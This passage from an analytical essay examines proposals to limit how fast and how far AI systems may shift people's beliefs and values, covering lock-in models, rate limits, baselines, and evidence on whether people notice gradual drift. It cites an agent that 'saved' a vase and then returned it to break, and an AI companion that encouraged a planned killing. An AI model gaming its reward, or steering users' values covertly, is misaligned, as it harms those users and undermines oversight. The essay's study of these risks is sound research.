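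Nobody knows how long the loss lasts, because participants did the final problems immediately after the researchers removed the assistant. Part of the loss may be frustration at losing help, and part may be missed practice, since the other group had just worked through a dozen problems by themselves. If missed practice is the cause, a little practice might reverse the loss. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use over years could be hard to reverse, but they can't confirm that from sessions of about fifteen minutes. They cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework also did worse later.

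None of these trials measured beliefs or values, but they bear on reversibility because reconsidering an opinion takes effort, just as solving a three-step fraction problem does. If Martin is used to asking a chatbot how good an argument is, he may be less inclined to work through the case against rent control on his own. The reading trial comes closest to testing this, and both success and willingness to try dropped clearly in it.

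### When a whole group has changed

A person who wants to go back to their earlier beliefs or values may find that everyone around them has changed too. Researchers can't easily give an entire community a persuasive chatbot and then take it away, so they have simulated this.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated 200 people discussing abortion for 50 rounds. Each simulated person was a language model with a profile drawn from a real Reddit user's posting history, and most favoured abortion rights at the start. The researchers added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority, and in some runs removed them partway through. When the agents left after round 10, the share of simulated people on the agents' side ended only 1 percentage point higher than in a run without agents. When they left after round 30, the share was still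 5.5 points higher at the end, 20 rounds later.

He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated people having begun to persuade one another. Once that happens, removing the AI system no longer stops the influence, because other people continue it. The size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues describe the run in which the agents were removed at round 30 as equivalent to one where they stayed throughout, but elsewhere they report a shift of 12.5 points when the agents stayed. The bigger uncertainty is whether language models playing Reddit users give way to a majority more readily than real people do.

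*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a group of users and an AI system that learn from each other. The users estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and the AI's answers. Those answers come from what users already believe, but users treat them as independent evidence. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

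Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives to the AI's. Each round trip from users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by *nab*. If *nab* is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks away and users reach the truth through their own observations. If *nab* is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from new observations grows only steadily, so new evidence counts for less and less and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users, *nab* is 0.25 if both weights are 0.05 and 4 if both are 0.2.

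Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only as long as the feedback loop between users and the AI. Each user keeps a separate tally of their own observations, so anyone who stopped trusting the AI would immediately go back to believing what those observations support. Real people don't usually keep their own evidence apart from what others have told them, and they would need a written record to do it even roughly.

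The same team ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions taken from Reddit and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real people, using about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over roughly a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the lock-in hypothesis predicts if new versions learn from recent users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed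 towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

They call this early-stage evidence, partly because something else may have changed around the same dates. The data also can't show whether anyone's beliefs had become harder to change. Users who bring fewer moral topics to a chatbot may still disagree about those topics as much as before.

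## How a limit on the speed of influence is defined

If a change gets harder to undo as it grows, people need to notice it early, and a limit on the speed of influence is meant to give them time. Kanwal and Tran make the most explicit proposal, which is to limit how much an AI system may shift a person's preferences and how quickly. They call this "bounded influence", one of five constraints in their framework.

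### The bounded-influence constraint

The constraint compares a person's preferences under an AI system with the same person's preferences under a baseline. The distance between the two at step *t* is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

An AI system satisfies the constraint if both of these hold:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ δmax at every step *t*
- *J* = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

| Symbol | Meaning |
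|---|---|
| *t*, *T* | The time step, such as a week, and the last step that counts |
| θₜ | The person's preferences at step *t* |
| π | The AI system's policy, or rule for choosing actions |
| π₀ | The baseline policy, such as intervening as little as possible |
| E | The expected value, an average over everything that might happen under a policy |
| *d* | A distance measure, which turns the difference between two sets of preferences into a number |
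| Δ(*t*) | The displacement, or distance from the baseline, at step *t* |
| δmax | The largest displacement allowed at any step |
| *J* | The sum of the displacements over all steps |
| *B* | The budget, or largest sum allowed |

Suppose each step is a week and θ is Martin's support for rent control out of 100. If his expected support in week 5 is 30 without the chatbot and 38 with it, Δ(5) is 8 points.

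### What the two bounds limit

Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as the "maximum permitted single-step shift" and intend it to limit speed. But Δ(*t*) measures how far Martin is from the baseline in week *t*, not how far he moved during that week, so the per-step bound is a displacement cap. If δmax is 12, the chatbot may move him 12 points on the first evening and keep him there, but it may not move him a quarter of a point a week for a year, because he would end up 13 points away.

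The budget is meant to limit the total change, but a shift uses up more of it the longer the shift lasts. The budget is measured in point-weeks, and one point-week is a displacement of one point for one week. With a budget of 100 point-weeks, a lasting 2-point shift uses up the budget in 50 weeks, and a 10-point shift does so in 10. After that, the system breaks the rule unless Martin returns exactly to the baseline, so a chatbot that taught him something true in January might have to persuade him to stop believing it by December.

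Influence that begins near the end of the period adds few point-weeks. Over 52 weeks, a chatbot could leave Martin alone for 44 weeks and then hold him 12 points from the baseline for the last 8, which adds up to 96 point-weeks. If a referendum fell in the final week, those last 8 weeks would be the most useful time to influence him.

Discounting later weeks would limit the total for a lasting shift, but it would also make late influence count for even less. If each week counted 2% less than the one before, a lasting 2-point shift would add up to at most 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 point-weeks, however long it lasted. Another option is to count each point of movement once, so that a lasting 2-point shift counts as 2.

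Counting duration against the limit makes sense if changes become more firmly established over time. He et al. found something like this in their simulation, where removing the AI agents late left a larger shift than removing them early.

### Shifts that cancel out

Both bounds compare averages. Suppose a chatbot raises half of its users' support for rent control by 20 points and lowers the other half's by 20. The average stays the same, so Δ(*t*) is zero, although every user has moved 20 points. The same happens with a single user if the chatbot is equally likely to push him either way. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use in Bob's model is stricter because it compares the probability of every course a person's views could take with the system and without it. It would therefore detect the single-user case.

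Comparing the full distribution of opinions across a population would reveal the split between users, but it could still miss other changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites a result by Lanzetti and colleagues that recommendations can influence every individual while the population's distribution of opinions stays the same. For example, if one user moves from 30 to 60 and another from 60 to 30, the distribution doesn't change.

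To protect individuals, the rule would have to average the sizes of their shifts, regardless of direction. That average is 20 points in the first example and 30 in the last. However, nobody can observe these individual shifts.

### A true rate limit

A true rate limit caps how much an AI system adds to a person's displacement in each step. The amount the chatbot adds in a given week is the difference between Martin's opinion at the end of that week and what it would have been if the chatbot had been inactive for just that week. With a limit of *r* points a week, this difference may never exceed *r* in either direction.

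A limit of 1 point a week rules out the 12-point jump on the first evening. But if none of the change fades, it allows 52 points in a year, enough to take Martin from 30 to 82. If total displacement matters too, it needs a separate cap.

Fading changes the result. If a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift fades each week and the system then adds *r* points, displacement in week *t* is:

*x*(*t*) = (1 − *f*) × *x*(*t* − 1) + *r*

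Displacement grows until the weekly loss, *f* × *x*, equals the weekly addition, *r*, so it settles at *r*/*f*. With 1 point added and a tenth of the displacement fading each week, it settles at 10 points. The table also includes a slower fading rate of 4% a week.

| Time | Nothing fades | 4% fades each week | 10% fades each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 10.0 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 26 weeks | 26.0 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
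| 52 weeks | 52.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Settles at | Doesn't settle | 25 | 10 |

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) derives a similar plateau for a person's reliance on an AI adviser, where reliance grows with use and fades when the person stops using it.

These plateaus depend on limiting what the chatbot adds. If the rule limited only the net growth in displacement, the chatbot could push harder to make up for fading. In a week when Martin was 10 points from the baseline and 1 point faded, it could add 2 points, leaving him 1 point further away. He would still reach 52 points in a year.

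The rule also needs a fixed time step. A limit of 52 points a year would let a system use all 52 in one night, while a limit per message would do little to restrain a chatbot that sends hundreds of messages.

A limit of one point a week is strict, since a single conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people more than nine times as far on average. Such a limit would make no sense for plain facts, because someone who learns that the bus doesn't run on Sundays should change their mind at once. A rate limit probably has to apply only to values and contested opinions, even though people's answers about policies mix these with factual beliefs.

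### Several systems at once

Martin may use a chatbot, a search assistant, a news app, a video service and a companion app. If each adds 1 point a week in the same direction, together they move him 5 points a week, though none breaks its limit. If none of this influence fades, he would pass 52 points in the eleventh week. If a tenth of it fades each week, he would settle 50 points from the baseline, instead of the 10 points that one product would cause. A company could produce the same effect by splitting one product into five.

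Testing systems one at a time or in small numbers may not reveal their combined influence. When He and colleagues varied the number of AI agents in a simulated population, they detected no effect with 5 or 20 agents, but did with 40. A system's influence can also be hard to detect when other systems have the same effect. If any four of Martin's five apps would have brought him to the same opinion, removing the fifth changes nothing, so each app seems to have no influence when compared with a baseline that includes the other four.

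A limit per person would avoid both problems, but someone would have to add up the influence that competing companies' products have on the same user.

### How slow a system must be for people to go back

A rate limit can help keep influence reversible. Let *K* be the displacement beyond which a change becomes hard to undo. Let *D* be the number of weeks from the start of the influence until someone has noticed it and stopped it. If nothing fades, a system that adds *r* points a week has moved the person *r* × *D* points by then. The change is still easy to undo only if *r* × *D* is no more than *K*, which gives the rule:

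*r* ≤ *K*/*D*

If *K* is 12 points and *D* is 6 weeks, the limit is 2 points a week. At 3 points a week, Martin would have moved 18 points by the time he stopped the influence, 6 beyond the point where going back becomes hard. If five systems influence him, they have to share the 2 points, which leaves 0.4 points a week each.

If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the displacement after six weeks is about 4.7 × *r*, so the limit rises to about 2.6 points a week. With the same fading, the displacement never exceeds 12 points if *r* is 1.2 points a week or less, even if nobody responds.

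The limit must be lower if the person responds gradually. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model users who become less likely to click on recommendations each time they find their opinion has drifted too far from where it started. Suppose that from week 6 Martin's response halves the chatbot's influence each week instead of ending it. He then moves another *r*/2, *r*/4, *r*/8 and so on, which adds up to *r*, so the rule becomes *r* ≤ *K*/(*D* + 1), or about 1.7 points a week.

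The rule's weakest assumption is that *D* stays the same at any speed. People may notice a change only once it is large, however long that takes. Suppose Martin notices once he has moved *s* points and then takes *R* weeks to respond. He ends up *s* + *r* × *R* points from the baseline, so the limit on *r* is (*K* − *s*)/*R*. If he notices at 8 points and responds in 2 weeks, the limit is still 2 points a week. But if he doesn't notice until he has moved 12 points, no speed is slow enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether slower change gives real people more chance to object.

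It is also unclear whether changes of mind have a definite *K*. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) describes a model, adapted from the physics of magnets, that suggests some do. In this model, when someone pays little attention to an issue, their opinion changes smoothly with outside influence. When they pay close attention, the same influence can leave them on either side, depending on where they started. Once the influence has changed their opinion, removing it may not change it back. If the model is right, *K* matters most for the issues people care about most.

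The *K*/*D* rule lets people move past *K* after they have had a chance to object. A displacement cap below *K* would keep every change easy to undo at any speed, without a rate limit, but it would also stop people from moving further when they wanted to, as students and therapy patients often do.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose Martin's support for rent control rises from 30 to 60 during a month with the chatbot. It would have been 32 without any AI system and 55 after a month of talking to a human campaigner. His displacement is 28 points against the first baseline and 5 against the second, so the chatbot would exceed a 12-point cap under the first but not the second. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. A company that could choose its own baseline would have a reason to pick one under which people's views already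 change a lot.

The baseline also affects an AI system's incentives. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using simple simulated agents that lose points for changing their surroundings.

One possible baseline is the starting state. In a simulated restaurant, this baseline gave an agent a reason to take a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have moved the restaurant away from its starting state. Similarly, a chatbot that had to keep Martin near his original opinion would have a reason to discourage him from reading anything that might change his mind.

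Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back on the belt to fall, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The chatbot that has to unteach Martin by December has the same problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that undoing one's effects is sometimes right, as when an agent opens a door to go shopping and closes it behind itself. They also warn that inaction isn't always safe, because a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. A companion app that suddenly stopped replying to an isolated user might also do harm.

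A third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, and a true rate limit uses this comparison. But a simple version misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks some steps later, and by then the baseline also has the vase on the belt. Similarly, a chatbot could recommend a forum that changes Martin's politics over the following months. Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing how things would develop with and without the latest action if the agent then did nothing more.

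The stepwise inaction baseline also restarts each week from a Martin who has already been influenced, so it can't measure how far he has moved overall. A rule with both a rate limit and a displacement cap therefore needs two baselines, one that restarts each week and one that starts when he first used the system.

With any baseline that excludes AI, a limit can rule out helpful influence on a person who is already changing for the worse. Suppose a man's enthusiasm for gambling would grow by 2 points a week without AI, and a chatbot keeps it level. His displacement then grows by 2 points a week, so a limit of 1 point a week would require the chatbot to let his enthusiasm grow. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough in cases such as addiction and violence, where protecting a person's agency may require intervening.

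### Penalties instead of hard limits

Designers can also penalize displacement instead of forbidding it beyond a fixed point. Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalties are more flexible, because an absolute ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a penalty on preference shifts with simulated users. It measured the shifts by comparing users' preferences with their original ones and with those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. An unpenalised recommender that planned ahead drove users towards one narrow set of preferences. The penalty cut the recommender's engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the score of the items users chose, judged by their original preferences, from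 −0.08 to 6.21.

Enough engagement can outweigh a penalty, but not a hard cap, which doesn't depend on how much a company values engagement. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a recommender that is rewarded for engagement and penalised for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise settle at, for polarisation, and for heavy exposure to recommendations. If the reward for engagement is too large, opinions in the model can grow more extreme without limit. In the simplest case, the condition for avoiding this is that the combined weight on displacement and polarisation exceeds the square of the engagement weight divided by four times the exposure weight. Doubling the engagement weight therefore quadruples the combined weight needed, if the exposure weight stays the same.

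### Choosing the distance measure

On a single 100-point scale, distance is the difference between two scores. With several topics, the designer has to decide how to combine the differences. If a chatbot shifts Martin's views by 3 points on rents and 4 on taxes, adding the shifts gives a distance of 7, while the straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², is 5. A cap of 6 would allow this shift only if distance were measured in a straight line. The gap between the measures grows with more topics, since one-point shifts on each of 100 topics give a distance of 100 by addition but only 10 in a straight line. Kanwal and Tran list both measures, along with others for preferences expressed as probabilities, and leave the choice open.

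Mariano and Frasca square the displacement, so a 10-point shift counts 25 times as much as a 2-point shift, compared with five times as much under Kanwal and Tran's budget. Squaring is more suitable if large shifts are disproportionately hard to undo.

Distance could also depend on which views a person can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty based only on whether an agent could restore the earlier state was at its maximum whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. They instead measured how much harder it had become to reach each possible state, and averaged the losses. By this measure, Martin's 10-point shift would count for more if it also left him unable to take opposing arguments seriously. This is closer to the idea of reversibility, but it would be much harder to measure than a survey score.

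The size of a belief change doesn't show whether the change was good. Wu and colleagues recommend also recording its direction, which would at least distinguish a user who moved towards the opposing side from one who became more entrenched. Lindner and colleagues argue that a distance measure for AI side effects has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless and beneficial ones. To make that distinction for opinions, a regulator would have to decide whether Martin ought to support rent control.

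## Whether slower change is safer

A rate limit seems to spare the regulator that decision, because it gives Martin time to make up his own mind. This works only if people use the time well and slow influence has no dangers of its own.

### Time to notice, think and talk to others

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without anyone giving them orders, because an AI system can change which goals they set. Chin and colleagues suggest slowing or rate-limiting interactions in which AI recommendations are rapidly shifting someone's ideology. This would give the person's beliefs time to settle and the rest of society time to moderate them. They don't propose a particular rate.

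Slower change gives other people time to influence the outcome. If Martin comes to support rent control over a year of conversations with a chatbot, his friends will argue with him and he may read about a city that tried it. If he changes his mind over a weekend, he may have discussed it only with the chatbot.

Chin and colleagues make a similar argument about humanity as a whole, which they think has usually adopted new goals gradually. In their example, Christianity grew in third-century Rome after Christians cared for plague victims whom others had left to die, so people could see the benefits before they converted. They suggest that the slowness of international institutions "may be a feature rather than a bug". Their history is selective, though, since slavery also stayed legal for centuries because change was slow.

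There may also be a psychological reason to want more time. People decide whether they have thought enough partly by how confident they feel. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) argue that this habit suits slower settings, where other people disagree with them and correct them over time. A chatbot replies at once, tends to agree and writes fluently, so a user's confidence can rise without any new evidence. The researchers offer a framework for future research and present its main claims as conjectures.

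*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument about time to whole cultures. Communities with very harmful practices have tended to lose out to others, which limited how far those practices could spread. People also develop cultural "antibodies", as when they slowly learned to be wary of spam emails and social media addiction. AI systems could produce and test new ideas so quickly that harmful ones, such as more compelling conspiracy theories or more absolutist moral codes, spread before people learn to resist them. The argument rests on an analogy with biological evolution, and Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how fast culture is changing.

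Limiting how fast each person changes would only partly address this. If a chatbot moves ten million people by a point a week in the same direction, each person changes slowly, but they all change together, so nobody is far enough ahead to warn the others. Chin and colleagues, who recognise the problem of small effects on many people at once, suggest that people outside the company check random samples of what AI systems are doing, and that regulators step in if the systems shift opinion too far or too fast. Another option is to release the chatbot to a small share of the population first, so that everyone else can learn from their experience.

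Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger companies' incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind others.

### A speed limit for technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a formal argument for gradual release in *Technology Speed Limits*. They model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, without knowing whether it is beneficial or harmful. The firm can't scale it back down. It learns both by expanding the technology and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and may weigh the gains more heavily against the harms than society does.

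Their "adaptive speed limit" is a cap on the scale of the technology that changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy:

- No other policy in the model, including taxes, gives society a better guaranteed result in the worst case, whatever extra information the firm has and however much it favours the gains.
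- If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

As in the forest example, the argument depends on option value. Society can still stop a technology if evidence of harm emerges while few people use it. But waiting also gives up the technology's benefits, so delaying a promising one is worthwhile only if people learn something from the delay.

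Because the theorems concern technology rather than beliefs, they apply fairly directly to how many people a company lets use a persuasive chatbot, but less well to how fast the chatbot changes Martin's opinions. His opinions may fade, whereas the firm in the model can't scale its technology back down. A more serious difference is that the regulator in the model judges outcomes by the same standard throughout, while Martin's standard may shift along with his opinions. He could therefore see what he learns by waiting as good news only because his standard has changed.

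The policy's name is also slightly misleading. The policy caps how large the technology may be at each date, so a firm that had held back could jump straight to the current cap. The equivalent for beliefs would be a cap on how far they may move, which changes as evidence comes in, rather than a true rate limit.

### Whether people notice gradual change

The case for slowness depends on people noticing what is happening to them, but small steps may be easier to miss than a large one.

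The best-known experiments on this are by Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They showed 76 people pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but the computer checked one approval in ten and charged them $5 if the estimate was too far off.

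The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same level. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, people approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the sudden one.

A second experiment with 74 people tested whether the gradual rise also affected their own judgment. After twelve rounds, participants estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money for accuracy. The average estimate was $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the sudden one. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people judge what they see next against what they accepted last time.

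These results are probably unreliable, though they would be a serious problem for rate limits if they were reliable. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of a representative study hadn't confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* describes evidence of fraud in other work by Gino, who denies wrongdoing.

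Research is mixed on whether small acts of misconduct lead to larger ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarises four experiments in which David Welsh and colleagues found that getting away with small infractions made larger ones easier to justify. But four experiments in *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017) found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they faced the choice directly than after engaging in minor corruption. Neither set of experiments tested whether people notice a slow change in their own opinions.

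There is little good evidence on whether people notice gradual changes in their own minds. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suspect that users often miss them, and use the word "drift" for a gradual shift away from a baseline, which the person may not notice. Chin and colleagues add that such a shift can feel like an authentic change in what one wants.

The best reply to this objection is to stop relying on people to notice the change. Chin and colleagues recommend that people write down their goals before using AI extensively, then review them periodically without AI input. They admit that this takes more self-awareness than the average user has, and propose public education modelled on SunSmart, Australia's campaign about sun exposure. An app could also schedule these reviews.

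Whether a person notices slow change depends on which earlier answers the current ones are compared with. Suppose a chatbot shifts Martin's answers by 1 point a week, and he worries only about differences of at least 6 points. If the app compares his answers each month with the previous month's, he sees a difference of 4 points every time and never worries. If it compares them with the answers he gave before he started using the chatbot, he sees a difference of 8 points after two months. The app therefore has to keep his original answers instead of replacing them at each review.

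### Whether slow change lasts longer

Slow influence might also be harder to undo. People remember material longer if they study it in several spaced sessions than if they study it all at once. A chatbot that made one argument for rent control every week might similarly fix its case more firmly in Martin's mind than one that made all its arguments in an evening. The weekly arguments would also keep renewing a change in his views that might otherwise fade.

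Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment on the social network X in which a stream of small influences had lasting effects. Gauthier and colleagues studied about 5,000 users and found that switching on the algorithmic feed, which chooses posts for each user, moved their political attitudes in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. But the experiment didn't compare this shift with an equally large one that happened quickly, so we can't tell whether it lasted because it was gradual.

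Some evidence suggests that slow influence is weak. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion far less than a single open conversation. We can learn little from this about persistence, however, because the initial changes differed so much in size. A better test would give people the same arguments either in one evening or over ten weeks, adjust the amounts until both groups had moved equally far, then measure how much of each change remained and how easily people could reverse it.

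If spacing turns out to make changes last, a rate limit would also need a limit on repetition. For example, once a chatbot had made its case for rent control, it might have to leave the subject alone until Martin raised it again. This would make it harder to run a long persuasion campaign while staying within the rate limit.

### True information with a deadline

A limit on how fast AI can change people's beliefs would slow the correction of false beliefs as much as their adoption. A tenant who wrongly thinks she can't challenge an eviction notice may have only days to learn that she can. In three exchanges, a chatbot has weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by an amount that would take about four months under a limit of 1 point a week. During those months, the limit wouldn't apply to friends who were spreading the theory in a group chat.

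Some changes in values are also urgent. In 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill her. An AI companion called Sarai had encouraged him. Chin and colleagues cite this as a case in which someone's goals may come to conflict with their own higher values. A rate limit might have slowed the encouragement, but one that applied equally in every direction would also have prevented a better chatbot from talking him out of the plan in one evening.

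A rate limit could exempt well-supported facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that presenting many facts is one of the most effective ways for a chatbot to persuade people. A chatbot could give Martin twenty true facts in favour of rent control and none against, and still stay within the exemption. Someone would also have to decide which facts were well supported, and early warnings about a danger are often disputed.

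A narrower exemption would probably work better. It could cover facts that a person asks for or needs for an imminent decision, provided the chatbot also includes important facts on the other side. The rate limit would still apply when the chatbot argued for one side of a contested question. Emergencies such as Chail's would need a separate exception for preventing serious harm, which is easier to justify because nearly everyone agrees on which way the chatbot should try to change the person's mind.

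Another option is to delay the action instead of the change of mind. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest a minimum delay before high-stakes decisions, and independent checks proportionate to the stakes. Martin could be persuaded tonight but wait a week before giving his savings to a tenants' campaign. A delay would also cover influence that gets people to act without changing their beliefs. It wouldn't suit the tenant with a Friday deadline, who also needs to act quickly.

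### The cost of holding values back

Slowness can also leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which each person has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps updating an estimate of its user's values, based on the values the user has held over time, and its influence pulls the user towards that estimate. Meanwhile, the values that work best change with circumstances, and people move towards them as they learn from experience.

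If circumstances change at a steady speed, each person ends up a constant distance behind. For a single person with an assistant, the lag is:

lag = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

Here *v* is the speed at which circumstances change, *w* is how quickly the person learns from them, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. Without any pull, the lag is *v*/*w*. With the model's default settings, where *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, the lag is twice that. If *α* is 0.5 and *λ* stays at 0.1, the lag is six times *v*/*w*. If *α* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.5, it is 1.2 times *v*/*w*.

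Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, a stronger pull always increases the combined error of the person and the assistant. Sudden change can be worse. In one simulation of an extreme shock, people with a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because they relied on an assistant as long as it agreed with them, even when both were out of date. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

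The model assumes that there is a best set of values for the circumstances and that experience moves people towards it. If circumstances reward cruelty, lagging behind is good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary, and say that their measure of success isn't meant as an ethical standard.

The result is stronger evidence against holding people near their old values than against a true rate limit. The assistants in the model pull people back, whereas an AI system can comply with a rate limit by saying nothing. Martin could still change his mind as fast as he liked in response to his friends, the news or his own experience. A rule that limited how far his views moved from where they started, whatever the cause, would be much closer to the model, because the chatbot would have to work against those other influences.

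But the distinction between limiting AI's influence and limiting how quickly people adapt matters less as people rely more on AI to find out about the world. At the start of a pandemic, people may have to rethink within days whether it is right to visit an elderly parent. If they mainly ask chatbots, a strict limit on how much chatbots may influence their views could also slow that rethinking. This is another reason to exempt the facts people need for decisions, and to review the limit when circumstances change suddenly.

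### The ten-minute conversation

Most people would see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but would object to brainwashing people into betraying all their previous ideals and obeying any order. In *New circumstances, new values?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers the possibility that such a conversation could itself be the brainwashing.

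We think short conversations are harmless partly because no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes. Armstrong thinks an AI system may well be able to, and points out that people have fallen in love in less time. Asking people whether they mind such conversations won't settle whether they are harmless, because people will answer assuming that the conversation will have ordinary effects.

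None of the persuasion experiments came close to rewriting a person's goals. They mostly shifted opinions on particular policies. The puzzle is still useful for designing a rule that has to work for stronger systems. A one-hour daily limit would allow six of Armstrong's ten-minute conversations, so the puzzle suggests limiting how much people change instead of how long they talk or how forceful the chatbot sounds.

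A true rate limit would forbid any conversation that changed a person's beliefs or values too quickly, however pleasant it was. Measuring the change afterwards would be too late to protect that person, so developers would have to test a system's effects in small steps before release and stop if a short conversation had an unexpectedly large effect.

The same reasoning should make us more wary of slow influence. When people change slowly, the influence usually comes from many others who want different things and lose interest or move away. An AI companion could pursue one aim for ten years, and might talk to its user more often than anyone else does. Our sense that slow change is natural may depend on human limits as much as our sense that a short chat is harmless does.

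### What slowness needs alongside it

Slowness is most useful for values and contested opinions, when the person will learn something relevant in the meantime and can still act on it. It can also help with the changed-judge objection, if the person compares their old and new views early enough. Suppose a chatbot would eventually move Martin by 40 points, and an app shows him his original answers after four weeks. At 10 points a week, he has already moved all 40 points and may no longer see the appeal of his old view. At 1 point a week, he has moved only 4 points and probably still judges by much the same standards as before, so he can still object to the change if those standards count against it.

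The comparison must also affect what the chatbot does. The chatbot should stop arguing for rent control if Martin objects, or if he doesn't respond, since he may not have looked at the comparison. It could pause each time his view has moved another 5 points and continue only with his permission.

Even so, a series of small permissions could lead Martin to a position he would have refused at the start. By the eighth request he has moved 40 points, and although he can see his original answers, he judges them by standards that the first seven rounds may have changed. Slowing the chatbot down further would only postpone this. To prevent it, the rule would need to limit how far Martin can move from his original answers, or require a review by someone whose views the chatbot hasn't been changing. Martin's friends could do the review, as long as they haven't been using the same chatbot.

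## Openness about intent and ease of refusal

Asking Martin's permission before each new round of persuasion protects him only if he knows what he is permitting and can easily say no. If he thinks the chatbot is only answering his questions, he has no reason to refuse. If refusing means losing an assistant he relies on at work, he may agree even if he would rather not.

Philosophers who write about the ethics of nudging have debated both problems. A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding options or much altering incentives. In the standard example, a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and cake further along the line, so more people take the fruit.

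### Easy and cheap to avoid

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", so people can still choose the option it steers them away from. But they admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Nudges often change how people see their options without their noticing, and people can't easily avoid an influence they haven't noticed.

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, offers a definition. An influence is easy to resist if a person who didn't want to go along with it could hold out without effort. This requires three things:

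- The person can become aware of the pressure.
- They can hold back the impulse it triggers.
- Neither the influence nor their circumstances seriously weaken these two abilities.

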